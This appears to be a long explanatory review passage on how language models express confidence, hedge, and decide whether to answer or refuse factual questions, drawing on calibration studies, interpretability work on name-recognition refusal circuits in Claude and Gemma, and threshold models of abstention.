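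The direction of the error can vary between models and between studies. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared chatbots with people across five studies. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Haiku overestimated their performance whenever they predicted it beforehand, while Claude Sonnet underestimated its own. When Sonnet rated its performance afterwards, it was underconfident in one study and overconfident in the next.

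### Stated confidence and the model's own probabilities

A more direct test compares a model's stated confidence with signals computed from its output, without checking whether its answers are correct. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, each model gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10, which the researchers compared with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. On two tasks with free-form answers, TriviaQA and the conversational question set CoQA, they instead used semantic entropy, a measure of how much five sampled answers varied in meaning.

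On the tasks with fixed options, the correlation between the two kinds of confidence on individual questions averaged only 0.135, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the scores. When Zhang and colleagues averaged both measures within each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation across those averages was 0.48. A chart of averages can therefore make stated confidence look fairly faithful even when it is almost useless for identifying which answers to doubt. Among instruction-tuned models, even the averages had a correlation of about zero.

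Stated confidence loses information about a model's internal probabilities partly because models use so little of the scale. They give many answers the same score even when the internal probabilities differ, so Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel. Models that spread their scores out more ranked their answers better, with a higher correlation between scores and internal probabilities, but their scores were also further from those probabilities. This finding comes from a regression across models and settings, so it doesn't show that making a model vary its scores would help.

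The low correlation is weaker evidence against a direct readout of memory than it might seem, because many of the tasks asked for judgments about grammar, paraphrase or inference, which require little recall. In the tuned models, the option probabilities also bunched near 1, leaving little variation for any score to correlate with. TriviaQA, which does test recall, showed a stronger association than CoQA. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, accuracy was fairly low but the two kinds of confidence agreed unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence there may follow the familiarity of the spelling, in which case the two agreed because both responded to the same misleading cue.

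Stated confidence can be useful even when it is only a weak signal of accuracy. In a small experiment with one model, GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and chose the final answer by majority vote, which was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised this to 75.3% with three verbal levels, from "uncertain" to "very confident", and to 78.3% with a score from 0 to 10.

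In Kumaran's experiments on commitment, token probabilities predicted correctness better than the confidence ratings reported by four models that answered without written reasoning. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical ratings and 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings on a scale of ten labels. When all the measures were used together to predict correctness, the ratings typically contributed only about 2% of the explained variation on their own.

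This advantage largely disappeared in models that reason in writing. Kumaran could compare ratings with token probability in seven combinations of model and question set, and the ratings did better in four. But token probability is a poor benchmark for such models. Much of their uncertainty arises during the reasoning, and by the time they write the answer, the preceding text may have made it nearly certain. A rating that reflects the reasoning can then be more informative than the probability of the final words.

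### Hedging words

Models may be better at expressing doubt in ordinary language than in numbers, and may use a word such as "perhaps" consistently but differently from people. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They prompted each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was uncertain. Like Yona and colleagues, they estimated internal confidence from the share of repeated replies that did not contradict the original, in this case for each sentence. For each model and dataset, they then averaged the shares across all sentences containing a given hedge to get that hedge's internal confidence. For example, if a model wrote "probably" in three sentences with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the internal confidence of "probably"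 would be 0.8.

For GPT-5, these averages were off by about 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on questions from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all stood for nearly the same level of confidence, with a spread of about 8% of their average. If "perhaps" and "almost certainly" accompany equally stable answers, the stability of the next answer is easy to predict, but readers learn very little from which phrase the model uses.

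For most models, the order of the hedges from least to most confident was fairly stable across datasets, but much of that stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings on different datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. It did not fall for Qwen3 1.7B, one of the smallest models. Overall, models were better at indicating that there was some doubt than at indicating how much.

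The same hedge accompanied more consistent answers on easier datasets than on harder ones. In GPT-5, the internal confidence behind a hedge, measured by agreement across repeated answers, had a correlation of 0.63 with the model's accuracy on the dataset. If hedging directly reflected memory strength, "probably" should indicate about the same strength on every subject. Here it seems to mean something closer to "less sure than usual for this kind of question", although this agreement is an imperfect measure of memory.

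Models seem to understand words for uncertainty, so misunderstanding them is unlikely to explain the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy. Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked models to translate phrases such as "highly unlikely" into numbers when the phrase described somebody else's uncertainty. Seven of the ten models gave numbers similar to those people give. But the models' numbers depended more than people's on whether the statement was actually true. The models apparently had trouble separating the speaker's confidence from their own knowledge.

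### Changing the confidence without changing the memory

A model's weights stay the same during a conversation, so changing the prompt can change its confidence but not what it has stored.

The wording of the request alone can have a large effect on stated confidence, yet *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks use a single prompt template. Zhang and colleagues varied their prompt and found that, when it included worked examples with confidence scores, the model's scores tended to be alike if the example scores were identical. The model's scores varied more if the example scores were close but different. Its ratings may therefore partly imitate those in the prompt.

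Zhang and colleagues also placed criticism, approval or an irrelevant remark before the question. All three raised the stated scores and weakened their correlation with the option probabilities. It is hard to see why criticism would raise a model's score if the score were a readout of memory. Telling the model to base its score on its internal probabilities did not reliably strengthen the correlation. When they dropped the request for a score, accuracy stayed the same and the option probabilities barely changed, so the prompt mostly affected how the model reported its confidence. Xu and colleagues likewise found that asking a model to answer as an expert or a layman, or as a person of a certain race, gender or age, shifted its stated confidence in line with stereotypes.

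It also matters whether a model expresses uncertainty in words, in numbers or by abstaining. Kumaran had to discard Gemma 4's numerical ratings on one question set because nearly all were 100, but could still use its ratings on the ten-label scale for the same questions. In ConfidenceBench, OpenAI's models and Gemini 2.5 often refused to give a particular word from a well-known book, whereas Claude and the Gemini 3 models almost never refused and gave low probabilities instead. Most of these refusals cited copyright, so counting them as admissions of ignorance would mistake a content policy for a gap in memory.

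Seeing its own earlier answer can also make a model more confident. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two figures was the latitude of a city. They then gave each model advice from a fictitious second model, labeled with a supposed accuracy, and let it choose again. This second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The researchers computed confidence from the scores of the two options, adjusted to match actual accuracy, so this experiment concerns token probability, not the model's stated confidence.

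Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden, compared with 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, its confidence remained almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden but was about 0.21 too high when the answer was visible, although the prompt contained no new evidence about the city. Simple copying doesn't explain this. In a separate test, models had to identify which of two numbers was even, and the prompt sometimes presented a wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed that wrong answer 74.5% of the time but changed its actual answer only 8.8% of the time.

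Opposing advice had the reverse effect. There is a correct amount by which confidence should fall when an adviser disagrees. If c is the initial confidence and a is the adviser's accuracy, then on a two-way question:

new confidence = c(1 − a) ÷ [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

If a model has 0.8 confidence in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers that confidence to 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as the rule prescribes. At that rate, its confidence would fall from 0.8 to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice raised its confidence only about 1.1 times as much as it should have.

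The clearest case is an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is chance on a two-way question, so the formula leaves confidence unchanged. But Gemma switched answers more often than not after such an adviser disagreed, if its first answer was hidden and its initial confidence was below about 0.77. A model whose confidence depended only on how well it remembered the city would not do this.

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers they could see. Gemma and GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice, but the researchers could not check o1-preview for this because its option scores were unavailable. *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (2026), a later journal article by Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and others, reports both effects in reasoning tasks as well as simple factual questions. Because both effects appear in the option probabilities, even if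 a model reported those probabilities perfectly, its stated confidence would still move away from the strength of its memory.

### A weak signal or a poor report

A model that states as much confidence in its mistakes as in its right answers may have no internal sign of which answers are wrong, or it may have one that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Ferdous's study of small vision-language models, which take images as well as text, contains a likely example of each.

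Ferdous showed two such models 100 food photographs and asked them to choose the dish from four options. They saw the original of each photograph and 18 damaged versions, with heavy compression, blur, glare, tilting, loss of resolution or darkening. Qwen2-VL-2B stated its confidence in each answer, and Ferdous compared this with the average token probability of its output. The other model, SmolVLM, almost never gave a usable rating, and in a pilot only one attempt in five produced one.

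Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On the original photographs, the AUROC was 0.49 for these ratings and 0.92 for token probability, but this comparison is nearly worthless because Qwen was right 99% of the time, so the figures rest on about one mistake. The conditions with more mistakes are better evidence. With the heaviest loss of resolution, accuracy was 92%, and the AUROC was 0.50 for the ratings and 0.95 for token probability. With the heaviest blur, the figures were 0.57 and 0.96. Each of these two conditions had only seven or eight mistakes, but both results suggest that Qwen had a useful internal signal that its ratings did not reflect.

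On the darkest photographs, Qwen's accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below chance, but its stated confidence was still 0.87. Token probability now did little to separate correct answers from wrong ones either, with an AUROC of 0.62 and a margin of error that included chance. Because this internal signal had mostly failed, even stated confidence that matched it perfectly would not have revealed the mistakes.

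Rescaling can't fix a confidence rating that hardly varies. On the original photographs, Qwen's ratings of about 0.90 were too low for an accuracy of 99%. Ferdous fitted a correction that raised these ratings and cut their calibration error from 0.090 to 0.002, but the same correction increased the error on the darkest photographs from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous also says the near-constant 0.90 may partly come from the prompt, which he chose after trying three versions on five items. Recognising a dish in a photograph is a different task from recalling a fact, so the study can't show which failure is more common when models answer from memory.

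Qwen gives about the same rating for a blurred photograph and a nearly black one, so researchers can't tell from the ratings alone that the causes differ. Studies of closed models such as those in ConfidenceBench have the same limitation. Access to token probabilities helps somewhat, but Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues note that a signal's success at predicting correct answers doesn't establish what it represents. To find out which signals a rating draws on, researchers have to intervene on the model's internal activity, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues did.

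## How recognising a name leads a model to answer

Experiments on model internals suggest that whether a model recognises the name in a question can determine whether it answers, before it tries to recall the fact. A refusal for lack of knowledge may therefore not mean that the model tried to recall the fact and failed.

### A refusal that is on by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers asked the model to name, in one word, the sport played by Michael Batkin, whose name they had invented. It replied with an apology and wrote that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. But when they gave it only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a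 conversation between a user and an assistant, it continued with "Pickleball". So the model can easily produce a sport for Batkin, but something stops it from doing so in a conversation.

It is hard to see what a model is computing from its neurons, because a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore build a replacement model, in which a more interpretable component replaces the MLPs and approximates their output. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this component had 30 million features, few of which are active at once. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features raise or lower one another and, ultimately, the score of the next word. Since the graph describes the replacement model and not Claude, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by turning features up or down in Claude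 itself.

The graph for the first word of Claude's apology had two competing pathways. Features related to sport pushed Claude to name a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly to apologise. Part of the "can't answer" activity came from features active in almost any conversation with a user, so the push to refuse seems to be present whatever the question is. The rest came from features for unfamiliar names. The fragments of Batkin's name activated these, and so did a general feature for first names, which suggests that Claude treats any name as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

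When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude the same question about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibited the "can't answer" features, which became weak or inactive, and Claude answered "Basketball".

As this account predicts, turning up the "known answer" features made Claude answer the question about Batkin. It named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Turning the same features down in the question about Jordan sometimes made Claude produce words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Other changes did not work as expected. Turning up the "unknown name" features was apparently not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the effects appeared only when the researchers pushed features far beyond their normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only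 part of the mechanism.

The two questions differ only in a surname, so a habit of refusing certain topics or phrasings would have led Claude to refuse both or neither. Its refusal therefore depends on something in its memory. But Jordan's sport is usually the first thing people learn about him, so this pair of questions can't show whether the refusal depends on Claude's memory of Jordan himself or of which sport he played.

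### A familiar name and a missing fact

Lindsey and colleagues separated the two by asking Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that produced language models. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in that field, but Karpathy was not one of its authors. The guess was reasonable, but it is puzzling that Claude guessed at all when it had refused to guess about Batkin.

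The researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, who is less well known and is one of the study's authors. Claude apologised and said Batson might be a researcher or author, but that it had no reliable information about a specific paper of his.

The internal activity for Batson resembled that for Batkin. Features for unknown names helped activate the "can't answer" features, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active. When the researchers turned on those "known answer" features, activity in the "can't answer" features fell and Claude invented a paper. The effect grew as the researchers activated the "known answer" features more strongly.

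For Karpathy, several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were already active, though less than for Jordan, and were suppressing the refusal. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually refused. The name "known answer" is misleading, since these features were active when Claude was about to give a wrong answer, most likely because it recognised Karpathy. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this as a misfire, in which a familiar name switches off the default refusal and the model makes up a plausible answer instead.

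Here, familiarity with a name was enough to let the model answer without recalling the fact. Familiarity is a decent rule of thumb, because a model that has read a great deal about someone can usually recall more about them. Refusing when the name is unfamiliar therefore avoids many invented answers. The rule fails when the person is famous but the fact is obscure. It probably also fails when a model remembers one fact well about somebody it hardly recognises, and refuses to give it.

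The Karpathy case shows that Claude's willingness to answer did not depend on being able to recall the right title. It does not show that Claude had no memory of his real papers. They may have been stored in its weights, with a more famous title produced instead, much as "BMW" was produced instead of "Volvo" in the example from Gekhman and colleagues. Similarly, the refusal about Batson does not show that Claude had stored nothing about his work.

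A direct readout does not easily explain this result. If the refusal simply reflected the strength of the retrieved fact, Claude should have refused both questions about papers, unless the wrong title also produced a strong signal. The result fits better with a rough internal estimate that uses familiarity as a cue. This estimate seems to concern the person more than the answer, and it already affects the first word of the reply, before Claude has written any title that it could check. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects real awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on who the question is about. They conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated versions of the circuit.

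### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found something similar in Google's Gemma 2 models, using many more names. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models to complete statements about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

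To find features that respond to this difference, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the residual stream x at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is a number that measures how active that direction is, and b is a constant. On any given token nearly all the a's are zero. For every direction, Ferrando and colleagues recorded how often it was active on the last token of a name, and computed a separation score:

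score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

A direction that was active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.75, the first rate minus the second. Each direction was scored separately on players, films, cities and songs, and only its lowest score counted, so it could not rank highest by detecting only obscure films. Reversing the subtraction gives a score for directions that detect known names. The most general directions of both kinds were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the separation between known and unknown names peaked around layer 9.

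The best "unknown" direction was active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men", and "Turquoise Submarine", presented as a Beatles song. Since "20 Angry Men" contains only ordinary words, the direction evidently responds to whether the whole name matches something in memory, not just to strange-looking words like "Joordan".

But these directions might register either familiarity or the availability of facts, because of how the researchers sorted the names. They counted a name as known if the model could recall at least two things about it. A name that the model recognises but can say little about, as with Karpathy and his papers, would tend to be discarded or even counted as unknown. Claude's answer about Karpathy is only one case, but it is better evidence on this point than the whole Gemma dataset.

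Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model refused to answer some of them. When they added the "unknown" direction, it refused nearly all of them for every type of name. Adding this direction also made it refuse to say where LeBron James was born, a question it otherwise answered correctly. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example the model went from refusing a question about Wilson Brown to stating that he was a professional baseball player, born on August 1, 1994. Steering had weaker effects in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

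These pushes were about twice the size of the residual stream, and pushes that large might cause refusals through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. A further experiment partly addresses this concern. The researchers edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write in the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply even though this edit adds nothing to the model's activity, which suggests that the model uses this direction when it refuses.

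Ferrando and colleagues found both directions in the base model, before chat training. A base model only continues text, so it has little reason to refuse, but telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones helps it predict what comes next. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training examples that encourage refusals to reduce invention. Ferrando and colleagues therefore think that chat training reused a mechanism that was already there. Claude's response to Batkin's name fits this account, because it answered "Pickleball" when the conversation format was missing and refused when it was present. On this view, chat training teaches the model to refuse and how to word the refusal, and when it refuses depends largely on the memory of names it had already formed.

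### Recognition also changes recall

Familiarity with a name seems to permit or block an answer, and Ferrando and colleagues found that it also affects the recall of the fact. The attention heads that extract facts about a name attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the "known" direction increased it. The changes were largest in these fact-extracting heads.

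This makes familiarity and recall harder to separate than the Karpathy case suggests. A sense that a name is unfamiliar can both weaken the retrieval signal and prompt a refusal, so refusals may correlate with weak retrieval even if weak retrieval doesn't cause them. The same effect could partly explain how steering produces invented answers. If the model attends more strongly to a name it has stored nothing about, the attention heads will still pass something on, perhaps whatever is typical of players with such names.

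Adding the same directions can raise refusals to nearly 100%, but it had only a modest effect when Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma outright whether it knew someone. They asked, for example, whether it was sure it knew a certain player, and compared the scores of "Yes" and "No". Gemma tended to score "Yes" higher, even for unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction to questions about known names weakened this tendency, and adding the "known" direction to questions about unknown names strengthened it a little.

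After a model recognises a name, its internal activity can still indicate that its answer may be wrong, even when it goes on to answer. In a separate test, Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions that chat models had answered, rightly or wrongly. In the first-generation Gemma 2B, one feature tended to be more active just before wrong answers, and it separated them from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

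### How much of the mechanism the experiments capture

The published evidence that Claude declines to answer by default rests on four conversational questions, about Batkin, Jordan, Karpathy and Batson. Lindsey and colleagues chose these questions because their method worked on them. Across all the behaviours they studied, the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their examples prove that a mechanism exists in certain contexts but don't guarantee that it operates in others. Anthropic adds that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

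The replacement model copies Claude's attention patterns, so the graphs don't show what produces them. In Gemma, recognition works partly by changing attention patterns. If the same is true in Claude, the graphs would be missing this part of the mechanism, which could be one reason the researchers needed such strong interventions to get an effect.

The Gemma experiments cover far more names and two other models, and they also show that recognition affects refusal. They don't establish that refusal is the default in Gemma, because that claim depends on the connections from conversation features to "can't answer" features, which Lindsey and colleagues traced only in Claude.

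### Other languages

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, tested whether models represent the limits of their knowledge the same way across languages. They trained linear probes on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 to tell sound questions from unsound ones in one language, then applied them to other languages without further training. Their main question set, in eight languages, paired questions with false-premise versions, for example asking when OpenAI released ChatGPT and when Google released it. At the best layer of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained on English was right 89% of the time in English and 79% in Khmer, where transfer was worst. Probes transferred worst in the early layers and best in the middle or upper-middle ones. The researchers found a similar shared structure using questions about real and invented entities in five languages.

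The findings of Xiao and colleagues are good evidence that the internal distinction isn't confined to English, but they are weaker support for the circuit in Claude. Google and OpenAI are both familiar names, so the ChatGPT questions test whether a model knows a fact, not whether it recognises a name. A model could also detect invented names by their spelling. Finally, the researchers read the signal but did not change it to see whether refusals in Thai or Khmer depend on it.

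When the prompt warned that the premise might be false, Qwen2.5 7B's success on false-premise questions rose from 31% to 42% in English and from 20% to 44% in Vietnamese. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models held information they had failed to use. But a warning might also just make a model more likely to reject any premise, and this comparison included only questions with false premises.

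### Models in which answering comes first

Newer open models do not all seem to start from refusal. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten of them, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. Just before the model's first word, they measured how far it leaned towards answering:

margin = score of the best word that starts an answer − score of the best word that starts a refusal

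A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for questions with no answer, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of them.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by putting an adjustable gate on every attention head and MLP, then training the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. About 5% of the parts mattered in a typical model. Those that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted refusal acted later and were often too weak to reverse the lean towards answering. In Claude, by contrast, refusal is the default, and recognition has to override it.

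Both findings can be true because the two studies used very different questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer, passages that lacked the needed information, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. None of these depends on recognising a name. The Claude circuit may explain one common reason for refusing but little about the others.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to three small chat models. Some questions were about well-known facts, some were about obscure ones, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, and some were about events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3 1.7B failed about two thirds of the obscure questions but refused none of them. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about recent events, almost all of which named a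 year. These refusals nearly always began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei concludes that this model answers by default, and that a date that looks too recent, rather than a weak memory, apparently triggers a refusal.

That could mean the model refuses only because of how the question is worded. To check, Kazei compared a probe of the model's internal activity with simple classifiers that were given only the question or, in some versions, the question with its subject area and category. The probe was better at predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, by 7 percentage points in Qwen and 16 in Gemma 2 2B. The model's internal activity therefore contains information about the coming refusal that these classifiers could not get from the question, though a better classifier might close some of the gap.

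Kazei also steered Qwen along the direction the probe had found. In a sample of 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, a strong push towards refusal made every reply open like a refusal, but only 30% of the replies ended up as refusals. In the others, the model gave a disclaimer and then answered. About half of the previously correct answers stayed correct under the same push. A push the other way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, so suppressing the refusal did not bring out hidden knowledge. The direction seems to control how the reply begins rather than what the model remembers. This doesn't contradict the effect on attention in Gemma, because Kazei intervened after the last layer, too late to affect the recall that precedes the first word.

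Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei groups it with Claude and Gemma as a model that refuses by default, and suggests that the default depends on post-training. This is plausible, since the three models had almost the same overall accuracy but very different refusal behaviour. But a high refusal rate can't show how the mechanism works inside the model. Llama and Qwen received the same questions, which included years, and Llama may simply respond more strongly to the years.

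## How a confidence threshold decides between answering and abstaining

Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 1.7B may have refused at such different rates because they differ in what they remember or in how confident they must be before they answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They first measured a model's confidence when it could not decline to answer. They then let it decline, altered its confidence by intervening on its internal state, and finally told it how confident it had to be to answer.

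### Adding an option to decline

The researchers made 1,000 multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions that are hard for models. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The model could reply only with the number of an option.

In the first round, the model had to pick one of the four options, and GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time. The researchers took its confidence from the token probability of the option it picked. The raw probabilities were much too high, so they divided all the option scores by a constant, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o. They chose the constant using 1,000 other questions, to bring confidence close to accuracy. If the best option scores 4 points higher than the only other plausible option, its probability is 98%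 before this correction and 73% after it.

In the second round, the same questions came with a fifth option, which was to decline. GPT-4o now answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and declined the other 56.6%. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues describe its choice with this rule:

P(abstain) = σ((T − C) ÷ τ)

C is the confidence measured in the first round, and T is the confidence threshold. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, so a model whose confidence equals its threshold declines half the time. τ sets how gradually the model shifts between answering and declining as its confidence crosses the threshold.

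For GPT-4o, the researchers put T at about 0.77 and τ at about 0.20. At a confidence of 0.57, the bracketed term is (0.77 − 0.57) ÷ 0.20 = 1, and the model abstains about 73% of the time. At 0.97, the term is −1, and the model abstains about 27% of the time. If τ were only 0.02, GPT-4o would decline almost every question at 0.57 and almost none at 0.97.

The 73% is the share of questions GPT-4o declines among all those with a confidence of 0.57. It is not the chance that the model declines a particular question on a given try, because the researchers ran GPT-4o so that it always gave its most probable reply, and it should normally do the same thing each time it sees the same question. So τ mostly measures how much the decision depends on things other than C.

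The value of T is less certain than that of τ. T is 0.77 in a fit that includes other properties of the question, but 0.56 in the published fit that uses confidence as the only predictor. In the confidence-only fit, the bracket in the rule becomes 2.746 − 4.871 × C, and GPT-4o would abstain 49% of the time at a confidence of 0.57 and 12% of the time at 0.97. The softness, τ, hardly differs between the confidence-only fit (0.21) and the fuller one (0.20). The slope is therefore better supported than the threshold. Near the threshold, an extra 0.1 of confidence lowers the abstention rate by about 12 percentage points.

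### What confidence leaves unexplained

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions better than any of the alternatives, but not very well. Confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.106, on a scale where 0 means a predictor is no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 means it predicts every choice with certainty. Adding the question's difficulty, ten numbers summarising its wording, and a score for how well Wikipedia passages matched it raised the figure only to 0.139. Those ten numbers keep just 23% of the variation in the representation they summarise, so they could easily miss the finer habits mentioned earlier.

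The researchers recorded Gemma 3 27B's internal activity in the first round, just before it answered, and used a linear probe to predict whether it would decline the same question in the second round. After they removed everything that the model's token probabilities and verbal confidence could explain, the activity still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Controlling for difficulty, wording and the Wikipedia score lowered this only to 0.75. At the end of the question, before the model had read the options, the corresponding figure was 0.62. Much of the signal that token probabilities and verbal confidence do not capture therefore arises while the model reads the options.

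Kumaran, Daw and colleagues leave open what this extra information is. It could be a finer kind of confidence or a reaction to the options, which the prompt gave the model reason to distrust. Every question had a correct option, but the prompt warned that some might not and told the model to choose 5 if it saw no clearly correct one, since it was "better to be safe than sorry".

A reply of 5 could therefore mean "I don't know" or "none of these". Suppose a model firmly but wrongly remembers that somebody else won the Rosenblatt Award. None of the four names matches, so it spreads its probability across them and declines. The rule treats this as low confidence, although the model declined because of a strong memory. The format also tests whether a model can recognise an answer, which Calderon and colleagues found easier than producing one.

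Kumaran's later experiments, in which models answer first and then commit to the answer or withdraw it, provide a partial check. He repeated the second step in four models with a neutral prompt that left out the cautionary wording. The models withdrew fewer answers than before, but they still withdrew wrong ones more often than right ones, and their ratings still predicted which answers they withdrew. With the standard prompt, four other models that reason in writing also withdrew wrong answers more often, by 5 to 26 percentage points, in all 16 combinations of model and question set. One of those sets asked for free-form answers, so the pattern isn't limited to multiple choice. But Kumaran led both studies at Google DeepMind, and the second extends the first more than it independently replicates it.

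Model selection also limits the original study. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions. Either a very low confidence threshold or no threshold at all would produce this result. Their conclusion that models use confidence to decide when to abstain therefore applies only to the four that abstained often enough to study: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

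### Steering the model towards and away from abstention

Confidence might predict abstention only because both depend on something else, such as an unusual topic. To test for a causal effect, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. They built the steering direction described earlier from second-round questions that Gemma had answered correctly, which they ranked by a margin:

margin = confidence in the best answer − confidence in declining

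Average confidence in the answer was 0.64 for the 25 high-margin questions and 0.29 for the 25 low-margin ones. Gemma answered all 50 correctly, so the direction could not simply have been separating right answers from wrong ones.

They then added this direction, or its opposite, while Gemma responded to 500 new questions. The added vectors were between 1.5% and 6% of the size of the residual stream, whereas those Ferrando and colleagues used to make Gemma 2 refuse were about twice the stream's size. Without any added vector, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. It declined 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. These figures are averages over layers 30 to 40, and the effect was largest at layer 31, halfway through the model. From the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence one, accuracy on the questions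 Gemma answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so roughly half the extra answers were right.

In terms of the rule, the push could have changed C, or it could have changed T and τ. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through each of two intermediate steps. One was a shift in confidence, measured as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of declining. The other was a change in the decision rule, meaning that Gemma became more or less likely to decline at the same level of confidence. The shift in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect and the change in the rule for 26%. These shares barely changed when the analysis controlled for question difficulty.

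The remaining direct effect, which passed through neither step, amounts to 39% of the total by the same arithmetic, bringing the sum of the percentages to more than 130%. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues explain that the logistic function prevents the parts from adding up to the total, and that only their relative sizes are meaningful.

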